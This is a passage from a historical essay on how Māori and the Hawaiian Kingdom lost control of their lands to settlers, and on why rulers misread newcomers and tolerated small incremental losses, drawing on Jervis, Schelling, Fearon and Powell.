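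Nōpera Panakareao, the leading chief at Kaitāia in the far north, had asked for a governor three years before the treaty. He was one of 61 chiefs who signed it on 28 April 1840, by Archives New Zealand's (2015) count. In the version given in WordDisk's *Nōpera Panakareao*, he said that the shadow of the land would go to the Queen and the substance would remain with Māori. Within about a year he feared the reverse, according to Angela Ballara's biography of him, cited in *Shadows of the Land*.

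Hobson had proclaimed British sovereignty over the whole country in May 1840, while his agents were still collecting signatures. According to the National Library of New Zealand, the settler population grew from 2,050 in 1840 to 5,000 in 1841 and 10,992 in 1842. Māori still outnumbered settlers by about sixteen to one in 1841. Panakareao had misjudged the treaty, but he recognised his mistake while Māori could still have done something about it.

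Heke, the first chief to sign, was also the first to go to war over British authority. The government had moved the capital from the Bay of Islands to Auckland and imposed customs duties, which hurt the Bay's trade. Heke and his followers cut down the British flagstaff at Kororāreka, the main port, four times between July 1844 and March 1845. The fourth time, Kawiti's men attacked as well, and the British abandoned the town. The British relied heavily on Nene, who fought against Heke. The war ended early in 1846 without a clear winner. The governor pardoned Heke and Kawiti and took no land, and the flagstaff stayed down until 1858.

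By then settlers were as numerous as Māori.

| | Settlers | Māori |
|---|---|---|
| 1840 | 2,000 | 80,000 |
| 1858 | 59,000 | 56,000 |
| 1874 | 299,000 | 47,000 |
| 1901 | 770,000 | 46,000 |

These figures come from Te Ara. The settler population grew mainly through immigration, and disease caused much of the Māori decline. A chief in 1840 could not have foreseen the gold rushes of the 1860s, though Rewa and Taonui had seen in Sydney how fast a British colony could grow.

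In 1858 tribes in the central North Island chose a king, Pōtatau Te Wherowhero, a Waikato chief who had not signed the treaty. They wanted to stop land sales and deal with the governor as one body. FutureLearn points out that a Māori king was consistent with the self-government the Māori text promised but looked like a threat to anyone who relied on the English text. In July 1863 Governor George Grey sent British troops into Waikato, and by April 1864 they had taken most of the district. About 10,000 soldiers came to New Zealand for the war. The government then confiscated more than a million acres in Waikato, including land that belonged to people who had not fought.

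The point of no return probably came during this invasion. Until then the King's supporters held the middle of the North Island, and fighting in Taranaki in 1860 and 1861 had ended in a truce. A historian who gives more weight to immigration might choose the late 1850s. Either way, Rewa gave his warning at least fifteen years before the loss was final, and Heke fought at least ten years before it. The chiefs had warnings but never agreed on how to respond. In 1845, for example, Nene and other northern chiefs still thought they had more to gain from the governor than from Heke.

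Parliament later removed the protection that Nene had valued most. Laws of 1862 and 1865 ended the Crown's sole right to buy Māori land and set up the Native Land Court, which turned tribal ownership into titles held by named individuals, at first usually no more than ten per block. These owners could sell without asking the rest of the tribe, and the costs of surveys and court hearings often forced them to. Māori owned about 80 per cent of the North Island in 1860 and 27 per cent in 1910.

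## The Hawaiian Kingdom and the American planters

Hawaii's rulers learned of Britain's annexation of New Zealand in 1840 and expected a foreign power to annex Hawaii soon. They kept their independence for another fifty years, then lost it to people who already lived in Hawaii.

By 1810, about thirty years after Captain James Cook's visits, Kamehameha I had united all the islands under his rule. He gave land to some useful foreigners on the same terms as to his chiefs. He could take it back, and they could not sell it. Meanwhile, new diseases were killing Hawaiians in enormous numbers. *A New Estimate of the Hawaiian Population for 1778* (Swanson, 2019) puts the population before contact at 683,200, though other estimates range from 200,000 to a million. Missionaries counted about 130,000 people in 1831 and 1832.

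### Malo's letter and the petitions of 1845

The best candidate for a first warning is a letter that David Malo, a scholar and royal adviser, wrote on 18 August 1837 to Kīnaʻu, who governed alongside the young Kamehameha III, and to Kekūanaōʻa, the governor of Oʻahu. Punahou Bulletin's *David (Davida) Malo* prints part of it. Malo compared the foreign powers to large fish that ride in from the dark ocean on a big wave and eat the small fish of the shallows. The foreigners knew that Hawaiians were few and their country small, he wrote, and "they will eat us up". He urged Kīnaʻu to gather the chiefs so that they could learn more about the outside world.

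Malo may have had a recent example in mind. Four weeks earlier, according to the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa's *October 23, 1837*, the captains of a British and a French warship had together pressed the king to let two Catholic priests stay. The British captain had already sent men to seize the ship where the priests were being held.

A more famous prediction of Malo's is much less reliable. Nupepa's *David Malo and a prediction, 1894* translates a newspaper story in which he tells the regent Kaʻahumanu that the missionaries' children and grandchildren will rebel. The newspaper printed the story a year after some of those grandchildren had rebelled, and dated the conversation to nearly fifty years earlier, more than a decade after Kaʻahumanu's death.

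While Malo's letter was about foreign states, thousands of commoners petitioned the king in 1845 about the foreigners he employed and the proposal to sell land to other foreigners. Punahou Bulletin's *Aftermath* quotes a petition asking him to dismiss his foreign officers and stop selling land. Petitioners from Maui pointed out that foreigners arrived with cash and Hawaiians had none, so an open market would soon ruin the Hawaiians. The historian Samuel Kamakau, reporting a conversation with village elders, wrote to the king that favouring foreigners would lead to "the government's coming into the hands of the foreigner", though perhaps not soon. Kamakau died in 1876, before the overthrow, so he can't have adjusted the letter to fit it.

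### A defence built from law

The king and chiefs had already begun to defend the country by making it look like a European state. A constitution of 1840 set up a legislature with an elected house. Ministries and a supreme court followed. Foreign captains usually came to enforce a resident's complaint, and a government with courts and written laws could answer them better than a king who ruled by spoken orders.

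Kamehameha III hired foreigners to run much of his government. In 1846 he told a British admiral that he could easily manage his own subjects but needed foreign officers to deal with cunning and persistent foreigners. These officers swore allegiance to him and gave up their old nationality. Their number grew from 14 in 1844 to 48 by 1851. Some served him well, but the policy gave foreign residents experience of government and a claim to a share in it.

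Diplomacy was the second part of the defence. In July 1842 the king sent Timothy Haʻalilio, a Hawaiian official, and William Richards, a former missionary, to seek recognition from the United States, Britain and France. While they were away, Lord George Paulet, the captain of a single British frigate, forced the king to surrender the islands to Britain. Rear Admiral Richard Thomas, Paulet's commander in the Pacific, gave them back in July 1843, after five months. That November Britain and France recognised Hawaii's independence and promised each other never to take possession of it. The United States also recognised the kingdom but did not join the promise.

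Diplomatic recognition worked well against European governments. French sailors wrecked government property in Honolulu in 1849 and then left without taking the islands. But the promise of 1843 did not limit what foreigners living in Honolulu could acquire there. A recognised state could also make commercial treaties, and the sugar planters later depended on one.

The third measure concerned land, which nobody in Hawaii could buy or sell before the 1840s. The government refused a British request in the 1830s for a treaty right to own land outright, and a similar American request in the 1840s. When the subject came up in the Privy Council in 1846, the king and chiefs laughed and said of the foreigners, "so they think we are fools". These refusals were organised resistance, and they began at about the time of Malo's letter.

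Banner's *Preparing to Be Colonized* (2005) examines why the government then changed its mind. Between 1845 and 1855 the government replaced the old system of shared rights with private titles, in a process called the Māhele, or division, after its central event in 1848. Banner argues that the king and chiefs expected annexation and wanted to keep their estates when it came. France had taken Tahiti and the Marquesas in 1842, and Paulet had shown how little force it would take to seize Hawaii. In December 1847 the king asked his Privy Council which lands a foreign power would respect if it took the islands. William Lee, his American chief justice, told him that a conqueror would respect private land unless the king had fought back.

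The plan followed from that advice. A new ruler would certainly take whatever belonged to the old government, and might ignore customary rights altogether, as the British had in Australia. The king therefore needed to separate his land from the government's. He also asked the council to enter his land in the same register as everyone else's, so that nobody could later treat it as public.

Other historians give more weight to money. La Croix's *Economic History of Hawaii* attributes the Māhele to the rising value of sugar land. A week before that council meeting, one of the king's ministers noted that the king wanted to sell and rent land for his own income. Fear of annexation explains the timing better, and nothing else explains the request about the register. But the government could have issued titles without letting foreigners buy land. It let them do so in July 1850, and the prospect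 of income better explains that decision. The chiefs in the upper house approved it unanimously. The elected representatives resisted at first because, an official recorded, they feared that foreigners would own all the land "and some day there would be trouble".

The division left the chiefs with about 1.6 million acres, the government with 1.5 million and the king with nearly a million. Commoners, the great majority of the population, received 29,000 acres in total. Many missed the deadline for claims, and some chiefs threatened tenants who tried to file. In one large sample, the average award was 2.7 acres for a commoner and 141 for a foreigner.

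Kamehameha III's precautions over his own estate failed. In 1864, after a royal inheritance dispute, the kingdom's supreme court ruled that the estate could pass only to the next monarch, and in 1865 the legislature barred monarchs from selling it. After annexation, the United States kept the land as public property. An American court upheld this in 1910, citing the Hawaiian ruling and statute.

### Sugar and the treaty of 1875

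Foreigners bought land quickly after 1850, often from chiefs who were short of cash. Mark Twain found in 1866 that Americans owned the great plantations, and a travel writer reported in 1874 that they owned almost all of them. The industry was still small because the American tariff on sugar ranged from 20 to 42 per cent between 1850 and 1870.

Sugar interests helped elect Kalākaua king in February 1874 over Queen Emma, an earlier king's widow who favoured Britain. He immediately sought a trade agreement with Washington. The Reciprocity Treaty, signed in 1875 and in force from 1876, let Hawaiian sugar into the United States and most American manufactures into Hawaii duty-free. The country changed fast, according to figures from La Croix and the Office of Hawaiian Affairs, a state agency for Native Hawaiians.

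| | 1872–76 | 1882–84 | 1890–92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar exports to the United States, million pounds | 21 (1876) | 114 (1883) | 224.5 (1890) |
| Plantation workers | 3,921 (1872) | 10,243 (1882) | 20,536 (1892) |
| Native Hawaiians | 51,531 (1872) | 44,232 (1884) | 40,622 (1890) |
| Native share of the population | 91% (1872) | 55% (1884) | 45% (1890) |

Settlers did not outnumber Hawaiians as they had outnumbered Māori. Most of the newcomers were contract labourers from China, Japan and Portugal, and only about 2,000 people in the islands in 1890 were American citizens. The Americans' strength was their property, which the American minister in Honolulu valued at over 10 million dollars in 1883. By the end of the century, foreigners and large estates held most of the land the government did not own.

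La Croix and Grandy argue in *The Political Instability of Reciprocal Trade* (1997) that the treaty, which ran for a limited term, also weakened the kingdom's position in later negotiations. Hawaii's planters had fairly little to lose when it was first signed, but they then spent heavily on mills and irrigation that would be profitable only if sugar kept entering the United States duty-free. Washington could therefore ask for more when renewal came up in 1883. It wanted the use of Pearl Harbor, near Honolulu, and Kalākaua refused.

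Signing the reciprocity treaty with the United States was a reasonable risk in 1875. The whaling ships that had supported Honolulu's trade had almost stopped coming, and sugar was the obvious replacement. Kalākaua could hardly have known that sugar exports would grow tenfold in fourteen years, but he could have foreseen that they would depend on a single buyer.

### The constitution of 1887

On 6 July 1887 a small committee of white residents forced Kalākaua to sign a hastily written constitution. People called it the Bayonet Constitution because an armed militia backed the committee. Osorio (2001), in *What Kine Hawaiian Are You?*, estimates that the conspirators represented about 500 residents and citizens, most of them white. The conspirators accused the king of extravagance and of taking a bribe over an opium licence, and these complaints had some substance. They also wanted the treaty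 renewed.

The king could no longer dismiss his ministers without the legislature's consent. Voters now elected the upper house, but only people with enough property or income could vote for it, which excluded most Hawaiians. American and European residents could vote without giving up their citizenship, while Asians could not vote. The kingdom had not previously used race to decide who was a citizen. In October, after an election under these rules, Kalākaua signed a treaty extension that gave the United States the use of Pearl Harbor.

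Kamakau's elders had predicted roughly this outcome 42 years earlier. Many Hawaiians opposed the constitution, but Osorio describes how they disagreed about whether to boycott the elections or to win them and amend the constitution. An armed rising in 1889 failed within a day. Attempts to change the constitution through the legislature failed in 1890 and 1892.

### The overthrow

Kalākaua died in January 1891, and his sister Liliʻuokalani succeeded him. On 14 January 1893 she tried to proclaim a new constitution that would restore the crown's powers and limit voting to the kingdom's subjects. Her ministers refused to sign it, and she agreed to wait.

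Her opponents had already formed a Committee of Safety of thirteen men to depose her and seek annexation. Six of them were born in Hawaii, and their leader, the lawyer Lorrin Thurston, was a grandson of missionaries. On 16 January John Stevens, the American minister, had 162 sailors and marines landed from the cruiser *Boston*, officially to protect American lives and property. They camped near the palace. The next day the committee declared a provisional government, and Stevens recognised it almost at once.

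The queen had about 500 soldiers, and the committee had perhaps 200 armed men. She yielded under protest until Washington could review what its minister had done, and she deliberately surrendered to the United States rather than to the committee. She had a good precedent, since Kamehameha III had yielded to Paulet on similar terms in 1843 and recovered his kingdom.

Sugar was only part of the reason for the overthrow. In 1890 the United States abolished the duty on all foreign raw sugar and began paying its own growers two cents a pound, which wiped out Hawaii's advantage. The value of Hawaiian exports fell from 13 million dollars in 1890 to 8 million in 1892. Planters stood to gain the American subsidy from annexation, but they also risked losing the labour contracts they relied on, and Claus Spreckels, the biggest planter, opposed annexation. Lawyers and businessmen did more than planters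 to organise the overthrow.

### Two inquiries and 21,269 signatures

Grover Cleveland became president in March 1893. He withdrew the annexation treaty that his predecessor had sent to the Senate and asked James Blount, a former congressman, to investigate. Blount reported in July that Stevens had helped bring down a friendly government and that most Hawaiians opposed annexation. Cleveland demanded the queen's restoration but was unwilling to use force. He had already handed the matter to Congress when Sanford Dole, who led the provisional government, refused the demand in December.

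The Senate's foreign relations committee, under John Morgan, contradicted Blount in February 1894 and cleared everyone except the queen. Blount had spent months in Honolulu but did not question several of the chief conspirators, while Morgan took sworn testimony but never left Washington. Morgan openly supported annexation, and no other committee member accepted all his findings. The other Democrats, including two who favoured annexation, condemned Stevens. Blount is therefore the safer guide on Stevens, whose quick recognition of the new government is in any case on record.

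In 1895 the new rulers, who by then called their state a republic, crushed a royalist revolt and imprisoned Liliʻuokalani. A new American president, William McKinley, signed another annexation treaty in June 1897 (Silva 1998, *The 1897 Petitions Protesting Annexation*). Two Hawaiian organisations held public meetings on all five main islands that autumn. One of them, Hui Aloha ʻĀina (the Hawaiian Patriotic League), gathered 21,269 signatures against annexation, according to the US National Archives. There were about 39,000 people of full or part Hawaiian descent at the time, including children.

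Four delegates took the petitions to Washington. When they left Washington in February 1898, the treaty had only 46 of the 60 Senate votes it needed, according to the University of Hawaii at Manoa Library. War with Spain then broke out, and Hawaii became valuable as a stop on the way to the Philippines. In July Congress annexed the islands by a joint resolution, which needed only a simple majority in each house.

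### When the kingdom was lost

Historians date the loss differently depending on whether they emphasise Hawaiian decisions or the effects of foreign law. In *No Mākou ka Mana* (2014), Beamer argues that the chiefs selectively adopted Western tools, from printing to international alliances, and combined them with an older Hawaiian way of governing. He objects to histories that treat Hawaiians as passive victims of contact. Silva makes a similar case for the 1890s in her work on the petitions. She helped bring them back to public attention after decades in an American archive, where few people could cite them against the belief that Hawaiians had accepted annexation quietly.

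If Hawaiians could still act through the state, they lost that ability only when American troops landed in January 1893, or when Cleveland's attempt to reverse the coup failed that December. The defeat of the annexation treaty in early 1898 could not by itself have restored the kingdom, because the men who had overthrown it still held the government.

*Dismembering Lahui* (Osorio, 2002) gives more weight to the effect of Western law on Hawaiians' idea of themselves as a nation. It traces the change from the first constitution in 1840 to that of 1887, which in effect gave political power to white businessmen. On this account, the point of no return was 1887 at the latest. It may have been 1850, when the government let foreigners buy land, or 1876, when the economy began to depend on a single market.

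The petitioners of 1845 support Osorio on one important point. The chiefs did make their own choices, as Beamer argues, but commoners had told them plainly that these choices would put foreigners in control, and the chiefs who opened the land market were best placed to profit from it. Yet 1850 is too early for a point of no return, because later governments could still have restricted land sales or refused to tie the country to one customer. Banner also thinks a ban on foreign ownership might have provoked a white revolt sooner. Tonga, another unified Polynesian kingdom, banned land sales to outsiders throughout the century and kept its monarchy, but it had less to attract planters and no harbour that Washington wanted.

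The best estimate is that the kingdom lost its ability to prevent displacement sometime between July 1887 and December 1893. After 1887 the opposition had little chance of changing the constitution lawfully, though the queen's troops might have beaten the committee if the *Boston* had not intervened. Malo's warning came fifty years before 1887, and the petitions came 42 years before it. Kamehameha III had acted on Malo's warning by making annexation harder for foreign states, but he rejected the petitioners' request to dismiss his foreign officers, who were running much of the effort to prevent annexation.

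## Why rulers placed newcomers in familiar categories

Kamehameha I gave land to useful foreigners on the same terms as to his chiefs. Valens admitted the Goths as earlier emperors had admitted refugees, and Mughal governors let the English trade for a fixed yearly payment. Each ruler placed the newcomers in a familiar category, an existing role such as merchant, tributary, ally or recruit. Critics say these categories kept rulers from seeing what the newcomers could become.

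### How a category shapes what officials notice

A particular office usually handled each category of newcomer, following a set procedure. In Bengal, customs officials dealt with merchants, so the government learned about the English mainly through disputes over duties and passes. Qing officials at Canton and in Tibet knew the British by different names. Each official knew what his own task required and often did not pass on reports unrelated to it.

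People also use categories to fill in what nobody has observed. In the model in Axelrod's *Schema Theory*, a person interprets incomplete and unreliable information by choosing a pattern he already knows and using it to extend his beliefs about the case. Siraj ud-Daulah expected the English to return to Calcutta humbly and with money, as beaten merchants would.

The political scientist Robert Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, explains why such beliefs survive contrary evidence. He cites an experiment by the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman, who showed people playing cards, some in the wrong colour, such as a red spade. People took longer to identify the odd cards and sometimes mistook them for normal ones. After correctly identifying one, they recognised others much faster. Jervis argues that governments likewise tend to see what they expect, especially when the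 evidence is ambiguous and they are confident in their view. Contrary evidence has less effect when it arrives bit by bit, because each piece is small enough to dismiss.

Another experiment that Jervis describes helps explain why it matters which official is in charge. Researchers gave business executives the same data and asked what would be best for the whole company. Their answers heavily reflected the departments they came from.

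Jervis thinks an error is hardest to correct when people have no concept for what they are facing, easier when they know the concept but doubt that it describes anything real, and easiest when they doubt only that it applies to the case in front of them. British and French leaders in the 1930s knew that a Napoleon was possible but did not think Hitler was one. The men who plotted against Siraj in 1757 were in much the same position. French troops had already installed rulers in Hyderabad, but none of the plotters is on record as applying that lesson to the English.

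Jervis uses China's very inaccurate image of the West in the mid-nineteenth century as an example of a missing concept. Factional politics and civil war explain more of the delay in Qing rearmament than ignorance does, which weakens the example.

Jervis does not think it is stupid to hold on to a belief. In 1795 the astronomer Lalande noticed that a star seemed to have moved, put a question mark beside the observation and so missed the discovery of Neptune. But an astronomer who revised his theories after every odd reading would make no progress. Jervis also denies that people who turn out to be right have usually been more open-minded. Winston Churchill fitted each Nazi action into his existing beliefs, just as Neville Chamberlain did. Synesius may have done the same with the Goths, since no good behaviour on their part could have counted against his comparison of them to wolves.

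Leaders can use a past event, as they use a category, to interpret something new. *Analogies at War* (Khong, 1992), a study of the American decisions of 1965 on Vietnam, argues that leaders use historical analogies to work out what they are facing, as well as to justify their decisions. President Lyndon Johnson wrote in a note to himself, "To give in = another Munich", referring to the 1938 agreement that let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. Because Johnson wrote it for himself, the note is better evidence of his thinking than a speech would be. *Beware of Munich* (Khong, 2021) reports that his friend Senator Mike Mansfield repeatedly told him that Vietnam was not another Munich.

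Analogies could help rulers see a threat as well as mislead them. Alivardi feared for Bengal because he compared his grandson with a murdered prince in Hyderabad. Liliʻuokalani, by contrast, followed the precedent of 1843 when she surrendered in 1893, but this time the men who took over lived in Hawaii, and Washington would have had to remove them by force.

### The story of Cortés as a god

The boldest version of this explanation is that Native peoples took Europeans for gods. The best-known example is the story that the Aztecs expected the god Quetzalcoatl to return from the east in 1519, the year Cortés arrived.

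Townsend (2003), in *Burying the White Gods*, argues that the story of the Aztecs mistaking Cortés for the returning god Quetzalcoatl was assembled after the conquest. Cortés's letters are the only surviving accounts that an eyewitness certainly wrote at the time, and he never claimed in them that anyone took him for a god. His former chaplain, Francisco López de Gómara, who had never been to Mexico, was one of the first to make the claim in print, in 1552. No pre-conquest source mentions Quetzalcoatl's departure or return. Parts of the story appear separately in early colonial texts, often about a mortal hero with another name. They first appear together in the Florentine Codex, a work on Aztec life and history that the friar Bernardo de Sahagún compiled with Indigenous students, in the 1560s.

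The story also has internal problems. In the same codex, people take an earlier Spanish captain for Quetzalcoatl in 1518, which undermines the supposed coincidence of the date. Cholula, the one city in the empire where the god was prominent, was the only one to mount a concerted attack on Cortés on his way to the capital.

Sahagún's students had a motive to believe that their families had read the omens correctly and been paralysed by them. They were sons and grandsons of the Aztec elite, whom people could blame for having been caught unprepared, and this story was easier to accept. The old men who told them about the war had probably fought in it when young, but they would not have sat in Moctezuma's council. The historian James Lockhart noticed that the Florentine Codex reads like a fable up to the outbreak of fighting in the capital and like a military record after that.

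The Aztecs often called the Spaniards *teotl*, which the Spaniards translated as "god". Townsend thinks the word was broader and could also mean a powerful, capricious being or a person who impersonated a god in a ceremony. Bernal Díaz, one of Cortés's soldiers, remembered a joke that depends on this broader meaning. Cortés sent Heredia, an old musketeer who was lame, scarred and blind in one eye, off with some local allies, who announced that they were bringing a *teotl* to kill the Aztecs.

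People in central Mexico normally identified a stranger by his home city or social role, but no one knew either for the Spaniards. After the conquest, Nahuatl texts that had called the Spaniards *teotl* began to call Cortés *tlatoani*, or ruler. On this reading, *teotl* was a label for people who fitted no familiar category. Jervis allows that complete unfamiliarity can speed up learning, because people soon realise that they do not understand what they are facing. Moctezuma behaved as though he realised this. He had the coast watched after the first Spanish ship appeared in 1517, and when Cortés landed, he sent painters to record the numbers of men, horses and boats.

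Some of Townsend's evidence for Moctezuma's inquiries was written down long after the events, as was the story she rejects. The report that he asked priests and scholars to search their books for the strangers comes from Diego Durán, a friar born in the 1530s. But Cortés himself wrote that he found Moctezuma's messengers in every town he visited. Townsend also holds that European technology meant some Spanish expedition was bound to conquer Mexico. That claim is much harder to prove, but her argument about the gods does not depend on it.

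### Captain Cook and the god Lono

The case of Captain Cook in Hawaii is harder to dismiss, because British officers described the ceremonies as they happened. Cook first reached the islands in January 1778. He returned that November, sailed clockwise around the island of Hawaii and anchored in Kealakekua Bay on 17 January 1779. Hawaiians called him Lono, the name of the god of their new-year festival, the Makahiki. During the festival, priests carried the god's image clockwise around the island.

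In *Captain Cook at Hawaii* (1989), the American anthropologist Marshall Sahlins argued that Hawaiians received Cook as the god Lono. On the day Cook landed, a priest and a British lieutenant held his arms out on either side, in the shape of the crosspiece on Lono's image. Men chanted, offered him a pig and rubbed him with chewed coconut. Hawaiian writers later described people treating the image the same way during Lono's festival. After Cook's death, two priests who had secretly brought part of his body to his ship asked when Lono would come back.

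Sahlins also checked the trading records of about fifteen of Cook's men. They mention no fish being offered from 26 November until 4 January, when some albacore appeared. Fishing was generally forbidden during the god's journey, but the king and chiefs caught albacore as part of the ritual. The match is impressive, but it depends on when the festival began that year. Sahlins considered two possible calendars and chose the one that best fitted the ships' records. He also accepted that Hawaiians might have added a month or improvised to suit Cook's movements, which makes the theory harder to disprove.

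Gananath Obeyesekere, a Sri Lankan anthropologist, replied in a 1992 book that Hawaiians had installed Cook as a chief named Lono, and that the story of their taking him for a god was a European myth about conquest and civilisation. In *How to Write a Cook Book* (1994), he defended the book and pointed out that a leading Hawaiian priest was also called Lono, so people shouting the name might not have meant Cook. He distrusted Hawaiian histories that Christian converts had written decades later, after epidemics, a political unification and the end of the old religion. He also wanted to allow for what he called practical rationality, the ordinary ability to judge a situation by its likely consequences.

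Borofsky (1997), in *Cook, Lono, Obeyesekere, and Sahlins*, reviewed the evidence on both sides and found serious faults in Obeyesekere's use of it. If the British tended to imagine that islanders worshipped them, they should have reported that Cook was worshipped elsewhere in Polynesia too, but they did not. Borofsky also found the record more ambiguous than Sahlins suggested. Priests wrapped Cook in red cloth, which may have belonged to a god other than Lono, and commoners prostrated themselves before him but chiefs did not.

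The two positions are closer than they seem, since Hawaiians thought some chiefs had divine qualities. The Hawaiian artist and historian Herb Kāne objected, in a comment published with Borofsky's article, that Polynesian languages had no word for "god" in the Western sense.

Borofsky points out that Hawaiians disagreed about Cook. The priests of Lono, who had the authority to say who Lono was, supported the British throughout. The British complained in their official account that the warrior chiefs paid more attention to their own interests. When the ships were about to leave in early February, the king and his chiefs kept asking when they would sail and seemed pleased that it would be soon. One chief asked about the British king, the number of his people and how they built their ships.

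Cook came back on 11 February. Three days later he tried to take the king hostage over a stolen boat, and Hawaiians killed him. Even if Sahlins is right that Hawaiians saw Cook as the god Lono, this did not stop them from asking practical questions or using force. The story of the white gods is therefore weak evidence that placing newcomers in the wrong category left people defenceless.

### Error, imposed role or polite fiction

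A ruler who called a foreigner a merchant or a tributary might have believed the foreigner was nothing more. He might instead have been trying to make the foreigner accept a subordinate place, or using a polite fiction that suited both sides. The official wording could be the same in all three cases, but other evidence can help distinguish them.

| | What the ruler tells his own officials | What he does | How he reacts when newcomers leave the role |
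|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere error | Much the same as he tells the newcomers | Takes only the precautions that the role calls for | Is surprised and slow to adjust |
| Imposed role | That the newcomers must accept their place | Uses rewards and threats to hold them to it | Punishes them |
| Polite fiction | Speaks more frankly about what each side gains | Bargains over money, land or troops | Keeps the wording while it is useful |

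In Bengal, Siraj sincerely misjudged the English when he left them at Fulta and waited for them to return as petitioners. Shah Alam's grant of 1765 was a fiction that both sides accepted, because he needed an income and the Company needed a lawful title.

At Jamestown, Wahunsenacawh tried to impose a role on John Smith. He offered Smith a town and cut off food sales when Smith did not keep to that role.

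In his edict of 1793, Qianlong also appears to have imposed a role on the British by treating them as tributaries. His secret orders to his coastal governors show that he did not think they were harmless tributaries, and Macartney, the British envoy, had never accepted that rank.

A ruler could try to impose a role on newcomers and still misjudge whether they would accept it. Wahunsenacawh had some reason to think that Europeans would give up if a settlement went badly. According to the New York Review of Books, Paquiquineo, an interpreter who had spent four years in Cuba, led the attack that destroyed the Spanish mission in Virginia after 1570. Philip II of Spain then cancelled further exploration of that coast. The English, however, kept sending people after far heavier losses.

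### When a familiar category stops working

Placing newcomers in familiar categories worked well as long as the newcomers needed something the ruler could withhold. This was true of the English in Bengal in 1690 and of most refugees Rome had admitted before 376.

The familiar category failed when the newcomers no longer depended on the ruler, even if they kept the same name and polite forms. In Virginia this happened when tobacco made the colonists want Native fields more than Native trade. In Bengal the dependence reversed after Plassey, when the nawab came to need the Company's soldiers. A customs official who watched every English boat on the river could still have missed this change, because it happened in the treasury and the army.

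Jervis suggests that governments should decide in advance what evidence would count against their beliefs and appoint people to argue the unpopular view. He admits that this takes effort and causes quarrels. A man could also lose his post for arguing the unpopular view, as Fujita Yukoku did in Mito.

For a nawab of Bengal, one useful sign that the English were more than merchants would have been their collecting taxes in the province as well as paying them. By 1760 they were doing so on a large scale, in districts given to them by the nawab Mir Qasim, who did not think they were merely merchants.

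## Why a series of small losses goes unresisted

A ruler could know what the newcomers were and still decide that no single demand was worth a war. New England sachems sold land one deed at a time, and each cargo that the English shipped through Bengal on a misused trade pass cost the nawab only the duty on it. Incremental encroachment, or gaining control in steps that each look too small to fight over, could explain late resistance even where nobody had mistaken conquerors for merchants.

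### Salami tactics

Deliberately imposing a series of small losses on an opponent is known as "salami tactics". *Salami Tactics* (2021) traces the term to the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who claimed in the late 1940s that he had beaten his rivals by getting them to abandon ever larger parts of their own party, "cutting them off like slices of salami".

The American economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment* (1966), joked that a child must have invented the tactic of advancing in small steps. A child who is told not to go in the water sits on the bank and puts his bare feet in. Then he stands up, which puts no more of him in the water than before. He wades about without going deeper, then goes a little deeper, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

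In Schelling's account, the tactic works because most commitments are vague. A government that has promised to defend its border will not start a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across it. The promise doesn't apply below some threshold, and usually nobody knows exactly where that is. An intruder can look for it by trespassing, which he can call an accident if he meets resistance and which gives him a precedent if he doesn't.

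An intruder who advances in small steps leaves the defender with the harder decision. Once the intruder has built a fort, the defender has to start a fight to remove it. Political scientists call a change that one side makes without the other's consent a fait accompli. In the model in *Salami Tactics*, the defender accepts the loss when it expects to lose more by retaliating than the present and future influence it would save. Because the defender considers future losses, the intruder has good reason to present each small gain as legitimate and as the last. This also helps the people on the defender's side who would rather not fight.

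States have taken territory by fait accompli far more often than by threats. In *By fait accompli, not coercion* (2017), the political scientist Dan Altman counted 112 such seizures between 1918 and 2016, but only thirteen publicly declared threats that made a state give up territory. His 2026 book, *Taking Territory*, covers 175 attempted conquests up to 2024. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), states attempting conquest before 1945 often started a war and then tried to occupy large territories, but since then they have more often seized a small region and tried to avoid a war.

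These figures don't show that small seizures usually go unresisted. They also don't show that seizures add up, because a single grab that led to nothing counts as much as one in a long series. New Books Network's *Dan Altman, "Taking Territory"* reports that miscalculated seizures set off many of the wars since 1945. Schelling also thought the tactic could fail, and gave the example of the Soviet Union, which kept adding to its presence in Cuba until the United States reacted.

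The older cases also differ from Altman's in that the newcomers often had permission. Farrukh Siyar exempted the English from customs duties, and the Hawaiian legislature let foreigners buy land. A ruler who had signed a grant could hardly treat its use as an attack, even when the total effect was much larger than he had expected.

### Why a promise to stop may be worthless

A defender who sees that more losses are coming might try to agree with the newcomers on where they will stop. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), explains why such agreements can fail even when both sides would gain from them. He imagines two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without an effective sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot.

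A similar problem arises when one side is growing stronger. Robert Powell restates Fearon's argument about this in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). The rising side can offer generous terms while it is weak, but nobody can make it keep them once it is strong enough to get more by fighting. The declining side foresees this and may attack while its odds are still good.

In the simplest version, the declining side's chance of winning is about to fall by an amount Δ, and a war would destroy a share *d* of whatever the two sides are fighting over. If the declining side cares about the future nearly as much as the present, it prefers to fight now when

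Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*

If war would destroy a fifth of the value in dispute, fighting makes sense only if the defender's chance of winning is about to fall by more than 25 percentage points. A fall of 2 points would justify fighting only if war would destroy less than 2 per cent. Powell concludes that large, rapid shifts of power lead to war. A slow rise is safer for the newcomers, because at each stage the defender does better by conceding a little than by fighting.

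Some concessions speed up the shift in power. Powell mentions Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967, where whoever held the territory would be stronger in the next dispute. Mir Qasim made a concession of this kind in 1760 when he gave districts to the Company, which could spend their revenue on soldiers.

A series of small losses can happen even when the newcomers act in good faith. The colonists at Plymouth may have meant their promise to Massasoit, but they could not bind the much larger number of English people who came later, or their own grandchildren.

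### An invented example

Judging each step separately can give the opposite answer to judging the whole series. Suppose, as an invented example, that a defender holds something worth 100 and each step by the newcomers takes 4. Resistance costs 20. If it succeeds, the defender keeps everything that remains, and if it fails, he loses everything. His chance of success is 0.6 before the first step and falls by 0.02 with each step.

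No single step is worth a fight on its own. At best the defender would lose 20 for a 60 per cent chance of saving 4, an expected saving of 2.4. But suppose he knows that the newcomers will go on until nothing is left. Before the first step, resistance would save an expected 0.6 × 100, or 60, for the same loss of 20. After eleven steps it would still save 0.38 × 56, or about 21. After twelve it would save only 0.36 × 52, or about 19, which is less than he would lose by fighting. A careful ruler would then no longer resist, even though he still has more than half of what he started with and a better than one in three chance of winning.

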